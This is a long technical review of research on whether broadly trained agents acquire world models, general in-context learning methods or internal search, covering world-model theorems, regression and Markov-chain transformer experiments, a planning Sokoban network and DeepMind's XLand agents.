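An agent that only has to choose well for the next step only needs to know which action is best. A robot lifting a plate can always use its wide grip without knowing whether that grip works 90% of the time or 20%, as long as no other grip works better. The same choice would also be optimal if every grip worked equally well, whatever the rate. But if the agent has a longer goal that it can meet in either of two ways, it has to know how often an action works to decide which way to try.

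Having many goals also matters, because an agent with one fixed objective may reveal very little about its environment through its behaviour, even if it pursues that objective perfectly. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) measures how much an observer with no prior knowledge of an environment would learn from the best policy for a single reward. This equals the number of states multiplied by the logarithm of the number of actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, the observer would learn about 46 bits about an environment with 100 combinations of state and action, each with its own set of probabilities for the next state.

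### Recovering a model from simulated agents

Richens and colleagues tested their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results. The agents learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount of experience. The extraction procedure used only the agents' choices on goals of depth 10 to 600.

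The average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.171, with 500 steps of experience and goals of depth 10, to 0.031, with 10,000 steps and goals of depth 600. For scale, the possible results of an action had an average probability of at least 0.2. Experience made more difference than depth. The error was 0.155 for the agents with the least experience at depth 600, but 0.066 for those with the most experience at depth 10.

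These agents did not satisfy the theorem's assumptions. At every depth, they failed completely on some goals, so their worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still worked because their average failure rate was low. Its error shrank as the agents became able to handle deeper goals, at about the rate given in the theorem.

However, the experiment tested only whether an outsider could recover a world model that the agent already had. The experimenters built each agent to estimate the transition probabilities from its experience and plan with those estimates, so the results do not show that varied training produces a world model. Showing that would require a different experiment, testing whether a network with no built-in model acquires one as its goals become longer and more varied.

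### Randomness, hidden states and patchy knowledge

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, February 2026) removes two of the theorem's assumptions. The extended theorem covers agents that choose at random, provided that δ is below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin over every either-or goal could succeed half as often as the best agent while revealing nothing about the drawer. The paper also shows that much simpler goals are enough, each offering a choice between two fixed sequences, such as several successes in a row or several failures in a row.

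The theorem extends to environments that the agent cannot fully observe, and it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the test goals have no deadline, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually get back to the drawer, and it has to think only about the opening bet. The goals also refer to the true states of the environment, so the agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, an optimal agent might need no knowledge of the transition probabilities. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might also make the result false.

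This makes the original theorem less surprising, because its test goals are close to direct questions about probabilities, and an agent that does well on them would naturally have the answers. Finding a tub when the sink is full of laundry takes other abilities, which the proof doesn't use.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves related results for agents that perform well on average over a distribution of tasks. This standard is more realistic than competence at every goal and better fits the agents in the experiment. Nayebi also treats predictions as bets and shows that a good agent cannot often bet on the wrong side. If the agent sees only part of its environment, it must have a memory that tracks what is probably true of the rest. When the tasks fall into separate blocks, the results also imply that the information the agent carries is separated to some degree. A broadly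 capable agent might therefore have a set of partial models.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, criticise the demand for one failure rate across all goals. They prove that a suboptimal agent without memory, which chooses from the current state and goal alone, will exceed any given failure rate below 1 on some sufficiently deep goal. The criticism is limited because many composite goals require an agent to keep track of its progress, which puts an agent without memory at a severe disadvantage, and because the 2025 theorem concerns only goals up to a fixed depth. But the experiment by Richens and colleagues supports the criticism in practice, since none of their agents met the uniform standard at any depth.

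Lu and colleagues replace that standard with a separate test for each transition. Where an agent passes, they guarantee an error of at most:

1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ)

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this bound is about 0.04 at n = 101, roughly half the earlier bound. At n = 1,001 it is about 0.03, slightly worse than the earlier bound, because the second term does not shrink with depth. The test also requires the examiner to know the true probability, or have a good estimate of it, in advance.

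Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door in a 625-state maze at transitions where an agent had passed the test, and a pen and paper at transitions where it had failed. The agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door, but it often got stuck in loops when told to write on the paper. Like the agents in the 2025 experiment, it planned with an explicit model. The model was accurate in some places and poor in others, and the agent could pursue long goals if they involved only the accurate parts.

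Lu and colleagues also prove that where an agent performs badly, an observer can invent a false model of the world under which the same behaviour looks competent. The observer therefore cannot tell from behaviour alone whether the agent has a poor model of that part of the world or plans badly with a good one.

### When the rules change

Richens and Everitt published a result in 2024 about agents that face changes in the environment instead of new goals. *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”* gives the intuition. If an agent keeps succeeding when someone disturbs its surroundings in many different ways, it must have learned what its success depends on, what those causes depend on, and so on back along the causal chain.

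As Richens and colleagues point out, the two results together imply that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. Suppose a kettle's heating element and indicator light always come on together. A robot that knows how often they come on when it presses the switch can plan for any goal in that kitchen, even if it thinks the light heats the water. Its mistake matters only when the bulb fails, because it then needs to know which of the two causes the other, and it usually can't work this out from the transition probabilities alone.

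Different kinds of breadth therefore require different knowledge. Pursuing new goals in a familiar world requires predicting what follows each action, while adapting to changes in the rules can also require understanding cause and effect. In the toy model of search, variety in the rules could also make a searcher harder to build, so search may be hardest to learn in the kind of training that requires the most knowledge.

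### From a model to a goal

None of these results shows that an agent has a goal of its own. Richens and colleagues study goal-conditioned agents, so they assume that the agent can pursue the goals it is given, and they derive the model from that. Their method also requires the observer to know which goal the agent has at each moment. They compare it with inverse reinforcement learning, in which researchers try to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour and a model of its environment. Richens and colleagues instead infer the model from the agent's behaviour and its known goal.

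The agent need not use the model to plan, either. A printed table could list which arm to raise for each value of k. Anyone could recover the figure of 0.7 from it, but the table doesn't predict or compare outcomes. Richens and colleagues state explicitly that they prove that a policy encodes a model, but not that the agent plans with it. The conference version of their work was titled *General agents need world models*, and "contain" in the later title is closer to what they proved. They also accept that people often handle new tasks with quick heuristics instead of deliberate planning.

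An agent that must handle every goal cannot rely on a table of stored answers. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, Cifuentes's formula gives roughly 2⁶⁰⁰ goals that offer a choice between two sequences of three subgoals, which is far too many to store an answer for each. The agent would have to compute answers as it went. It could do so by search, but a direct calculation or a set of heuristics that share parts might also work. Researchers have found signs of planning by examining the insides of some networks, but the theorem does not imply that agents plan.

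Having a model of the world does not amount to having a lasting objective. A weather forecasting program contains a detailed model of the atmosphere but has no goal. Some proposals for safe AI rely on this separation by building systems that only predict and never act. Conversely, if the robot whose goal is bare counters obeyed every instruction during a test, an observer would recover the same probabilities as from a robot with no goal of its own.

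The theorem still gives the breadth argument some support, because it shows that an agent can't handle long and varied goals well unless its behaviour reflects a good deal about how its environment works. Whatever heuristics the agent uses, together they must determine the probabilities of common transitions quite precisely. If the network holds that information in a form its other parts can use, it already has much of what search requires, and gradient descent has less left to build. Richens and colleagues suggest that agents may gain abilities they weren't trained for in this way, since a small set of simple tasks could force them to learn enough about the world to handle, in principle, any other task.

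The defender would need to stress how long the goals are as well as how many there are. An agent needs no model for tasks that end at the next step, even if there are a thousand of them. A hundred either-or goals about one drawer can be enough to show roughly how often it sticks. The goals in present-day household training are mostly short, and only a few of the chores in RoboCasa365 have 15 or more subtasks. Even if a robot came within 10% of the best possible success rate on every composite goal of depth 15, the theorem would still allow an error of 0.2 in the estimated probability of an event that happens half the time.

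## Do networks given more varied training replace stored answers with a general method?

The results on world models describe agents that are already competent. To find out what varied training produces, researchers train copies of the same small network on different numbers of tasks, then test each copy on tasks it wasn't trained on. Most of these experiments use a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer reads a sequence, such as some worked examples followed by a question, and predicts what comes next. If its predictions improve as it reads more examples, with no change to its weights, this is called *in-context learning*.

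A network can solve a familiar task either by recognising it from the examples and using an answer stored during training, or by computing the answer with a method that would work equally well on a new task.

### How many regression problems are enough?

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on linear regression. Each task has a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The network sees a sequence of at most 16 inputs x, each also a list of eight numbers, paired with outputs y = w·x plus random noise. It has to predict the output for each new input. Before training, the experimenters drew a fixed number of tasks at random. Every training sequence used one of those tasks with fresh inputs and noise, so the tasks repeated even though the examples never did.

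The best possible strategy is known for each case. If only the training tasks exist, the best predictor compares the examples with every stored list and averages the lists, giving more weight to those that fit well. If any task is possible, the best predictor is ridge regression, a standard formula that estimates w directly from the examples. For tasks with one hidden number instead of eight, the formula is:

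ŵ = Σxy / (Σx² + σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, which was 0.25 in the experiment.

Suppose training contained only two tasks, w = 2 and w = 5, and the network is then given a new task with w = 3. After two examples in which x = 1 and y = 3, ridge regression estimates w at 6/2.25, or about 2.7, and after ten such examples it estimates about 2.9. The specialised predictor settles on 2, the closer of its two stored tasks, and further examples increase the weight it puts on 2.

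With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the specialised predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it behaved more like ridge regression. It then did better than the specialised predictor on new tasks and slightly worse on the tasks it had trained on.

To find the number of tasks at which the behaviour changes, Raventós and colleagues trained the network for longer on the same set of tasks. With sets of 1,024 to 16,384 tasks, the extra training made the network more specialised. With 32,768 tasks or more, it brought the network closer to ridge regression. The threshold therefore lies between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. For a smaller network, it was between 2,048 and 4,096.

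Three results count against the idea that the network still relied on stored tasks and had so many that one was always close to the new one. The specialised predictor has all the same tasks available, yet at the threshold it did much worse on new tasks than the network. The network also outperformed a version of that predictor that blurred each stored task by the best possible amount. Finally, when Raventós and colleagues gave each task 32 hidden numbers instead of 8, the threshold rose only about fourfold, although the number of tasks needed to cover all the possibilities grows exponentially with the count of hidden numbers.

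This looks like the crossover that the toy model predicts as the number of tasks grows, except that ridge regression is a direct calculation, not search. The experiment supports the claim that variety can replace stored answers with a general method, but that method need not be search.

### From memorising to learning

An earlier experiment used tasks that are harder to summarise in a formula. In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) made tasks from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each task, they scrambled the images with a random linear transformation and shuffled the labels, so a 7 might count as "3" in one task and "8" in another. The transformer read labelled images from one task and then had to classify the next one.

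As the number of tasks increased, the network's behaviour went through three stages. With few tasks, it classified images from familiar tasks correctly straight away and gained nothing from the examples. With more tasks, it improved as it read examples, but only on tasks from its training, because it was using the examples to identify the task. With at least 8,192 tasks and a large enough network, it improved on new tasks too. A tester can easily mistake the middle stage for learning, because the network improves with every example even though it is only recognising a task from its training.

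The general method also worked on other kinds of image. The network was trained only on digits. After reading 99 examples of a new task, it classified the next image correctly 74% of the time for digits, 62% for pictures of clothing and 19% for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Guessing would give 10%. An ordinary classifier trained by gradient descent on the same examples scored 70%, 51% and 15%, so the low score on photographs is partly due to having only 99 examples.

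Varied training alone was not enough. A simpler network that received one image and no examples could fit a number of tasks roughly proportional to its size, but it never generalised to new ones. Among networks that read examples, the amount of information they could carry forward from those examples predicted success better than their number of weights.

Kirsch and colleagues also found that performance barely improved for about 35,000 training steps and then jumped as the general method developed. Training on more tasks lengthened this plateau, so some networks trained on very many tasks were still on it when training ended at 50,000 steps. Larger training batches shortened the plateau. Using the same label order for part of every batch removed it, because the network could memorise that easier part first and then learn the general method.

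This is direct evidence on whether gradient descent can find a general procedure at all. In this experiment, variety made the general method worthwhile but also harder to find, and some repetition helped.

### A race between two circuits

In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) attributed the switch in a small transformer to the relative speeds at which two circuits develop. A circuit is a part of a network that carries out a particular computation. They rejected the explanation that this transformer switched because it ran out of room to store answers.

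*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) tested this explanation by interfering with the race. The tasks were ten-state Markov chains, which move between states at random with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The network read a sequence from one chain and predicted the next state. The general method is to count which states followed earlier appearances of the current state. The specialised method is to work out which training chain produced the sequence and use that chain's stored probabilities.

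The general circuit appeared above a threshold of about 94 training chains. Gibson and colleagues raised this threshold in two ways, and limited storage cannot explain either increase. The threshold roughly doubled when they slowed the circuit's development without changing what the network could compute or store, and it rose about tenfold when they sped up memorisation by telling the network which chain it was reading.

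Of 64 networks trained with exactly 94 chains and different random seeds, some soon developed the general circuit, while others had not developed it after 50,000 steps. This suggests that chance can determine which mechanism a network ends up with near the threshold.

Gibson and colleagues also confirmed that the specialised networks were retrieving stored chains. They found a set of numbers inside these networks that summarised which chain was in use. When they replaced those numbers with the ones from a different chain's sequence, the network made predictions for that chain instead.

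| Experiment | Tasks | Threshold | Behaviour above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raventós and colleagues, main network | Regression with eight hidden numbers | 16,384 to 32,768 | Close to ridge regression |
| Raventós and colleagues, smaller network | The same | 2,048 to 4,096 | Close to ridge regression |
| Kirsch and colleagues | Classifying scrambled images | At least 8,192 | Learns new tasks from examples |
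| Gibson and colleagues | Markov chains with ten states | About 94 | Counts which state follows which |

The number of tasks a network needs before it switches to a general method depends on the tasks, the network and how the experimenters defined the switch, so these results give no general threshold. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) analyses a simplified model in which the switch comes when the number of tasks equals the number of dimensions in each task. For regression with eight hidden numbers, that would be only eight tasks.

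### Longer training can undo the switch

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that a network can lose a general method after learning it. Their networks read eight labelled images of handwritten characters and then had to label a ninth. The training data had 1,600 kinds of character, each with a fixed label, and the eight examples always included some of the same kind as the ninth image. The networks could therefore either memorise all the labels or copy the right one from the matching examples.

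To tell these strategies apart, Singh and colleagues tested the networks on sequences in which they had randomly relabelled two kinds of character as 0 and 1, so memorised labels were useless. Accuracy on this test rose and then declined, even though performance on the training task kept improving. An earlier study with the same settings had stopped after 500,000 steps, before accuracy peaked. Most of the new runs lasted 50 million steps.

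In-context learning faded more slowly when the training images covered more kinds of character than when they included more examples of each kind. Singh and colleagues compared two training sets of 256,000 images. One had 12,800 kinds of character with 20 images of each, and the other had 1,600 kinds with 160 images of each. The set with more kinds also produced stronger in-context learning. Making the network deeper did not reliably help. A moderate penalty on large weights seemed to stop the fading, at least for as long as the experiment ran, but a heavier penalty brought it back.

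Transformers trained on linear regression behave similarly. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues found that when the number of training tasks is intermediate, these transformers first act like ridge regression and later specialise in the tasks they were trained on (*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, 2025).

According to Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, this is the result of a trade-off between fit and complexity. The specialised predictor fits the training data better, because it knows exactly which tasks can occur. The general predictor is simpler, because it has no list of tasks to store. Wurgaft and colleagues combine the two effects in a score:

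η = γN^(1−α)·L − C

N is the amount of training, L is the specialised predictor's advantage in fit, and C is its extra complexity. The constants α and γ describe how quickly the network learns from evidence. A positive score favours the specialised predictor and a negative score favours the general one. Early in training, N is small, so the score favours the simpler, general predictor. As N grows, the specialised predictor's better fit can outweigh its extra complexity.

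The two predictors are tied when N = (C/γL)^(1/(1−α)). Adding tasks raises C, because there is more to store. It also lowers L, because a long enough list of tasks gives nearly the same predictions as the general method. If α = 0.5 and the extra tasks double C and halve L, the reversal takes 16 times as much training. Variety can therefore make a general method last much longer without making it permanent.

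Wurgaft and colleagues tested the theory on regression, classification and predicting draws from an urn of coloured balls. After they fitted three constants in each setting, including one that adjusts how complexity counts, the theory closely predicted the networks' outputs (for regression, it accounted for 97% of the variation). The time to reversal grew faster than the number of tasks, as expected. The close fit also gives some support to the disputed premise that gradient descent favours simple solutions, since the fit depended on assuming it. But the researchers measured complexity by how far they could compress a predictor's code and data, which they accept is a crude guide to what is difficult for a transformer.

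*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) instead explains generality as a form of underfitting. It finds that the general solution is approximately the specialised solution without its fine detail, so a network learning the specialised solution passes through something close to the general one on the way. On this account, a network can be general without ever favouring a general method.

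In-context learning, which here means copying a label from the examples, may use some of the same parts of the network as remembering the label from training, even though the two strategies compete. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes both effects in one network. It also reports that in-context learning lasts if the same image appears in the examples and the question. Copying the label is then as reliable as remembering it, so further training no longer favours memory.

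### Does the general method always fade?

Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, worked out when each strategy should appear in a model of documents on different topics. Each topic has its own fixed frequencies for the words in a vocabulary of K words. A document consists of words drawn at random from one topic, and the network predicts each next word. The general rule estimates the chance of a word from the document so far:

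(times the word has appeared + 1) / (words read + K)

This rule works for any topic, including new ones. The specialised predictor identifies the topic and uses the frequencies stored for it. Cagnetta and Christensen show that the amount of data needed to learn the general rule doesn't depend on the number of topics. Specialisation begins once the number of training words exceeds the number of topics times K, which is roughly the number of frequencies to store.

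With 512 topics and 32 words, that is 16,384 training words, or 128 documents of 128 words each. With 1,024 topics, the general rule would appear just as early, but specialisation would need twice as much data. Transformers trained on these documents followed both predictions closely.

Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that the general phase must end as the training data grows, unless something limits the network's parameters or its training. They also object to calling the next phase "memorising", because the specialised network stores the topics rather than the training documents, and it predicts new documents on those topics better than the general rule does. Specialisation is therefore an improvement for a developer whose system will only face its training tasks.

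Gibson and colleagues estimate that their network had too few parameters to store more than roughly 7,000 Markov chains accurately enough to specialise, so with more chains it would use the general method indefinitely. With fewer chains, the general method lasts for a time proportional to 1/(7,000 − K)², where K is the number of chains. By that formula, it lasts 36 times longer with 6,000 chains than with 1,000. The 7,000 figure is an extrapolation, since the networks were still slowly improving on their training data when the runs ended.

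Other results conflict on whether the general method can last permanently. In Raventós and colleagues' regression experiment, networks above the threshold kept moving towards ridge regression even when training lasted four times as long. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), errors on new tasks also fall throughout training when there are many training tasks, but rise when there are few. However, Wurgaft and colleagues observed a slow drift towards specialisation even with very varied training, and they dispute the earlier claim that no such drift occurs. A finite experiment cannot rule out that the general method would fade with longer training. Raventós and colleagues also reduced the learning rate during training, which could have slowed any drift towards specialisation.

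### A Sokoban player that plans

None of the general methods described so far involves search. The clearest evidence that networks can learn to search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a grid of walls until each box is on a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can trap a box in a corner and make the level impossible to solve.

In 2019, Guez and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a network called DRC to play Sokoban on 900,000 generated levels. They gave it no planning procedure and no model of the game. The network is recurrent, so it feeds its intermediate results back into itself and can keep computing before it moves. It solved more levels when it had extra time to compute. Taufeeque and colleagues later found that a network of this type sometimes paces back and forth in difficult positions, which gives it more computing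 steps before it commits to a course of action.

Planning could explain this behaviour, but so could a heuristic that becomes more accurate with time. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) therefore examined the network's internal activity, starting with probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a particular piece of information from that activity. The probes could predict where the agent would go and which way it would push the boxes well before it did so.

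A successful probe shows only that information is present, and a network might represent its future moves without using them. Bush and colleagues tested this by inserting a different plan into the agent's representation. The agent's behaviour changed to match the new plan, so the plans do affect its actions. The plans also emerged at the same stage of training as the agent began to benefit from extra computing time.

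Bush and colleagues tracked how the agent's plans develop and found that the process strongly resembles a search that works forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, building several parts of the plan in parallel. This comparison is qualitative and less secure than the evidence that the plans exist and guide the agent. Still, together with the interventions, it makes the agent's behaviour hard to explain as purely reactive.

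The result partly addresses the reachability worry, because ordinary gradient descent produced something like search in a network that nobody had designed to plan. It does not show that the variety of levels was responsible. The game and the architecture may also have contributed, since some mistakes in Sokoban can be prevented only by foresight, and DRC's structure is well suited to repeated calculation. To separate these influences, researchers would need to apply the same probes and interventions to agents trained on far fewer levels.

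### Accurate orbits without gravity

A network trained on varied examples can also make very accurate predictions without learning the general law behind them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in many simulated solar systems, which all follow Newton's law of gravity. Under this law, the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them.

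The network predicted the planets' positions very accurately. As *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) summarises the result, gravitational forces still did not emerge in its internal representations, even with a network the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and 20 billion tokens of training data. (A token is one item in the sequence that the network reads.)

Vafa and colleagues' test, called an inductive bias probe, examines how a network extrapolates. They train the network further on a small amount of data for a new task, then examine its predictions for cases it hasn't seen. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should extrapolate in terms of forces. When they trained theirs to predict forces, its predictions fitted no single law, and the best-fitting formula changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

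In the same test on the board game Othello, networks trained to predict legal moves instead tended to treat two positions as alike if they allowed the same next moves, even if the pieces stood in different places. This is enough to predict which moves are legal now, but it loses information that a player needs for planning.

A network predicting planetary orbits could plausibly use a geometrical shortcut. A planet orbiting a star follows an ellipse, so the network can extend the curve from part of an orbit without using mass or force. Kepler described orbits this way decades before Newton explained them. Training on more solar systems does not make this shortcut fail, because curve-fitting works there too. *From Kepler to Newton* argues that inductive biases, the built-in tendencies that make a network more likely to learn some solutions than others, guide which kind of world model it develops.

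Failing to recover Newton's law is therefore different from memorising orbits. The network may well have had a general method for continuing orbits, but that method didn't extend to a kind of question that was absent from its training.

### Sums from overlapping rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) found that language models do simple sums with a large collection of heuristics, even though arithmetic seems ideal for a general method. The procedure taught in schools is short and works for any pair of numbers.

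They traced the answers to individual neurons, the units that make up a network. Many of these neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern and raise the probability of every answer that fits it. For example, one neuron late in the network raises the probability of answers such as "5", "05" and "005". They classified it partly as a rule for results between 4 and 6.

Together, such rules can give an exact answer. For 37 + 48, one neuron might boost answers in the eighties and another might boost answers that end in 5. Only 85 fits both, so the network can reach the right answer even though neither neuron adds the two numbers or carries a digit.

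Nikankin and colleagues found that combinations of these rules accounted for most of the models' accuracy on the sums they tested. Such a collection of rules is neither a table of memorised sums nor the method taught in school. Because each rule applies to many sums, the collection can answer some that never appeared in training. If a test only included new sums of the same size, researchers could easily mistake the collection for a general procedure.

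### Why the outcomes differ

Shared structure explains part of the difference. In regression and the Markov chains, one compact procedure solves every task, and knowing it works almost as well as knowing the particular task. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) shows in a theoretical model that variety speeds up learning when the tasks share structure, and that training otherwise takes as long as it would for a single task. But shared structure is not enough, since all solar systems obey the same law and all sums follow the same rules. The training task must also reward using that structure over any available shortcut.

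Greater network capacity can help or hinder generalisation. A network needs enough capacity to carry out the general method and keep track of the examples, as the image experiments showed, but extra capacity beyond that can make specialisation easier. Wurgaft and colleagues found that widening part of their networks led to more specialisation, and Raventós and colleagues found that enlarging their small network raised the number of tasks it needed to learn a general method. A bigger network trained on the same tasks may therefore be less general, but in experiments by Singh and colleagues, wider networks kept their in-context learning for longer.

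Whether a network uses a general method also depends on how long it has trained, so a single test at the end of training can mislead. Two networks with the same score on familiar tasks may be at different stages, one still using a general method and the other already specialised. Repeated tests on new tasks during training would reveal the shift to specialisation, whereas the training score would only show improvement.

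Finally, the studies differ in how well they rule out shortcuts. Relabelling characters prevents a network from relying on memorised answers, and replacing an internal plan shows whether the agent uses it. Adding training tasks also usually changes other things. *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026), which trains networks on between 1 and 16 kinds of mathematical task, controls for two of these changes. One control removes the training tasks most similar to the test, so that a good score cannot come from a near-copy. The other doubles the training on 16 tasks, so that each gets as much practice as it would in a set of eight. Otherwise, a network trained on 16 tasks might fail because it had too little practice on each.

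A network can learn a general method for one family of problems without having a goal. A regression network can estimate any list of hidden numbers, but it doesn't act to bring anything about. The Sokoban agent comes closer to having a goal, since it forms plans and carries them out. But training rewarded it for the same thing in all 900,000 levels, and its plans last only as long as the puzzle. Its success on new levels is evidence that it can adapt to new situations, but doesn't show that it could pursue a different aim on request, such as gathering the boxes in a corner, or that it has an objective that would persist outside the game.

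## What did the XLand agents learn from a vast range of generated games?

The Sokoban agent formed plans, but its aim was the same in every level. Experimenters also have to vary the goals to test whether variety produces an agent that can pursue many of them. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) did this in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, using XLand, DeepMind's generator of 3D worlds and games. Their agent trained on about 700,000 games in which the worlds, goals and other players varied, while the physics and controls stayed the same. The toy model most clearly favours search under these conditions.

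### How XLand generates goals

An XLand world is a walled landscape with floors at different heights, some joined by ramps. It contains cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours. Each player sees the world in first person and carries one of two gadgets. The first gadget freezes an object in place for five seconds, and the second removes an object or a player for three seconds.

Goals consist of simple relations, such as holding, seeing, being near or being on something, each of which is either true or false at any moment. An *option* is a set of relations that must all be true at once, and a goal offers one or more options. If a true relation counts as 1 and a false one as 0, the reward at each step is:

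r = max over options of (min over the relations in that option)

For example, a player might have the goal "hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere, or see the opponent while near a yellow sphere". A player who stands near the yellow sphere with empty hands and no opponent in view earns 0 per step, and picking up the purple sphere raises this to 1. A game lasts 900 steps, or two minutes, so a player can earn at most 900.

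Each goal in XLand is built from three options of three relations each, chosen from about 200 relations. Stooke and colleagues calculate that this allows more than 10¹⁸ different goals and 10³⁷ two-player games. These figures don't measure how many different policies the games require. "Hold the purple sphere" and "hold the yellow sphere" are separate goals, but a player can use almost all the same skills for both.

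The agent receives its own goal as an input, along with an image of what is in front of it and information about what it is holding. It doesn't receive the other players' goals or its own reward, so it has to judge from what it sees whether it has succeeded.

### Choosing the training games

A random game from this generator is often useless for training because it is either too hard for the agent to earn any reward or so easy that the agent has nothing left to learn. Stooke and colleagues therefore tested each proposed game with ten attempts by the agent and ten by a player that acts at random. They kept the game only if the agent rarely scored highly but usually beat the random player by some margin, and the random player did badly.

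The thresholds for these tests also changed during training. A population of agents trained in parallel, each with its own thresholds. When one agent clearly outperformed another, the weaker agent copied the stronger one's weights and thresholds, with slight changes to the thresholds.

Early in training, the agents also needed an incentive to explore. An agent that can't see its reward risks losing it by disturbing a world that may already satisfy its goal. *Self reward-play* removes this deterrent by rewarding the agent for meeting its goal, then for undoing it, then for meeting it again. If the goal is to have a cube near a sphere, the agent is rewarded both for bringing them together and for separating them afterwards.

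Training ran through five generations. Each new generation began by imitating the best agent of the previous one, and that agent also joined the pool of opponents and partners. The first two generations used self reward-play, and the last three used the ordinary reward.

### Performance on new games

The test set had 1,678 combinations of world and game, each played with seven different sets of co-players. To compare games with very different maximum scores, Stooke and colleagues divided the agent's score on each game by the best score that a mixture of previously trained agents could achieve. A score of 100% therefore means that the agent matched those agents, not that it played perfectly.

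| | After two generations | After five generations |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks with any reward | 91% | 95% |
| Normalised score, 10th percentile | 23% | 82% |
| Normalised score, median | 79% | 112% |

The 10th percentile means that the final agent scored at least 82% on nine out of ten test games. The difference between the columns also shows that earning some reward is a weak standard. After two generations, the agent could reach a rewarding state in 91% of tasks, but it scored far below the reference agents on many of them.

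Stooke and colleagues examined the tasks in which the final agent earned no reward and concluded that no human could solve them either. Most required the agent to make another player hold an object or stand on a particular floor, and in one, a physics bug had put the object out of reach. The agent earned some reward in every other test task, though reward on a single step out of 900 was enough to count.

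Another test weakens the excuse for these failures. In one of 42 hand-designed tasks, the agent had to get another player, which was programmed to follow it, onto a particular floor. The agent only had to walk there, but it never worked this out. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that having other players in training might push a network to represent how those players choose. This agent had trained with many co-players, but that had not taught it to discover what this co-player was trying to do. After another 30 minutes of training on an easy version of the task, it succeeded consistently.

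The agent averaged 585 points across the hand-designed tasks, at least 65% of the best possible score. These tasks included versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. Neither game had appeared in training, but the agent had played games with closely related goals, such as seeing another player who was pursuing a different goal.

### Why variety was not enough

Stooke and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered by retraining agents without them. In a setting similar to the third generation, removing the selection of training games cut the 10th-percentile score by about 65%, even though the generator and the rest of the method stayed the same. Replacing the evolving population with a simple set of eight agents lowered it by about 20%. In an earlier stage of training, agents with neither task selection nor self reward-play learned nothing useful, whereas agents trained with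 the full method earned some reward in 84% of tasks after 16 billion steps.

An agent trained on games sampled uniformly from the whole generator nominally has the broadest training distribution, but it learns much less than one trained on a selected part of it. The toy model can't account for this result because it assumes that all training can go into either search or heuristics. In XLand, many random games contributed almost nothing to either. Selection kept the agent training near the limit of its ability, where small improvements earned more reward, and this eased the reachability problem.

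The experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from the effect of difficulty. As the agents improved, the selected games had stronger opponents, more direct competition and fewer options for earning a reward. They also required more changes to the world before the agent could succeed. Although nobody set this progression directly, the agents may have needed a particular order of increasingly hard games as much as a wide range of games.

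### A comparison of options, built in

The agent's designers supplied part of its ability to evaluate goals. When a goal has several options, the best possible player can expect at least as much reward from the whole goal as from its most valuable option. If "hold the purple sphere" is worth 300 points and "stand on the orange floor" is worth 450, a goal that allows either is worth at least 450.

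Stooke and colleagues built this rule into the network. Its goal attention module estimates how much reward the agent would earn if it concentrated on each option for the rest of the game. If an option's estimate exceeds the one for the whole goal, the module switches the network's internal state to the one for that option. Training also penalised the network when its estimates broke the rule, and the finished agent followed the rule about 90% of the time.

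Comparing options by their predicted reward is a small piece of search, but the engineers built this comparison into the agent, so varied training did not have to discover it. Training only had to produce the reward estimates, and a network can learn that a visible sphere is usually worth 450 points without simulating how to reach it. After the researchers had removed the evolving population, replacing the network that makes this comparison with a simpler one lowered performance by roughly another 30%. The built-in comparison therefore helped, but the agent could still learn a good deal without it.

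### Three episodes, each with two readings

In one of three episodes that Stooke and colleagues describe in detail, an agent could earn reward by putting a black pyramid on an orange floor or near a yellow sphere, among other options. It could see the pyramid and the floor, so it started with the first option. About two and a half seconds into the game, the sphere came into view, the estimated value of the second option jumped, and the agent took the pyramid to the sphere instead.

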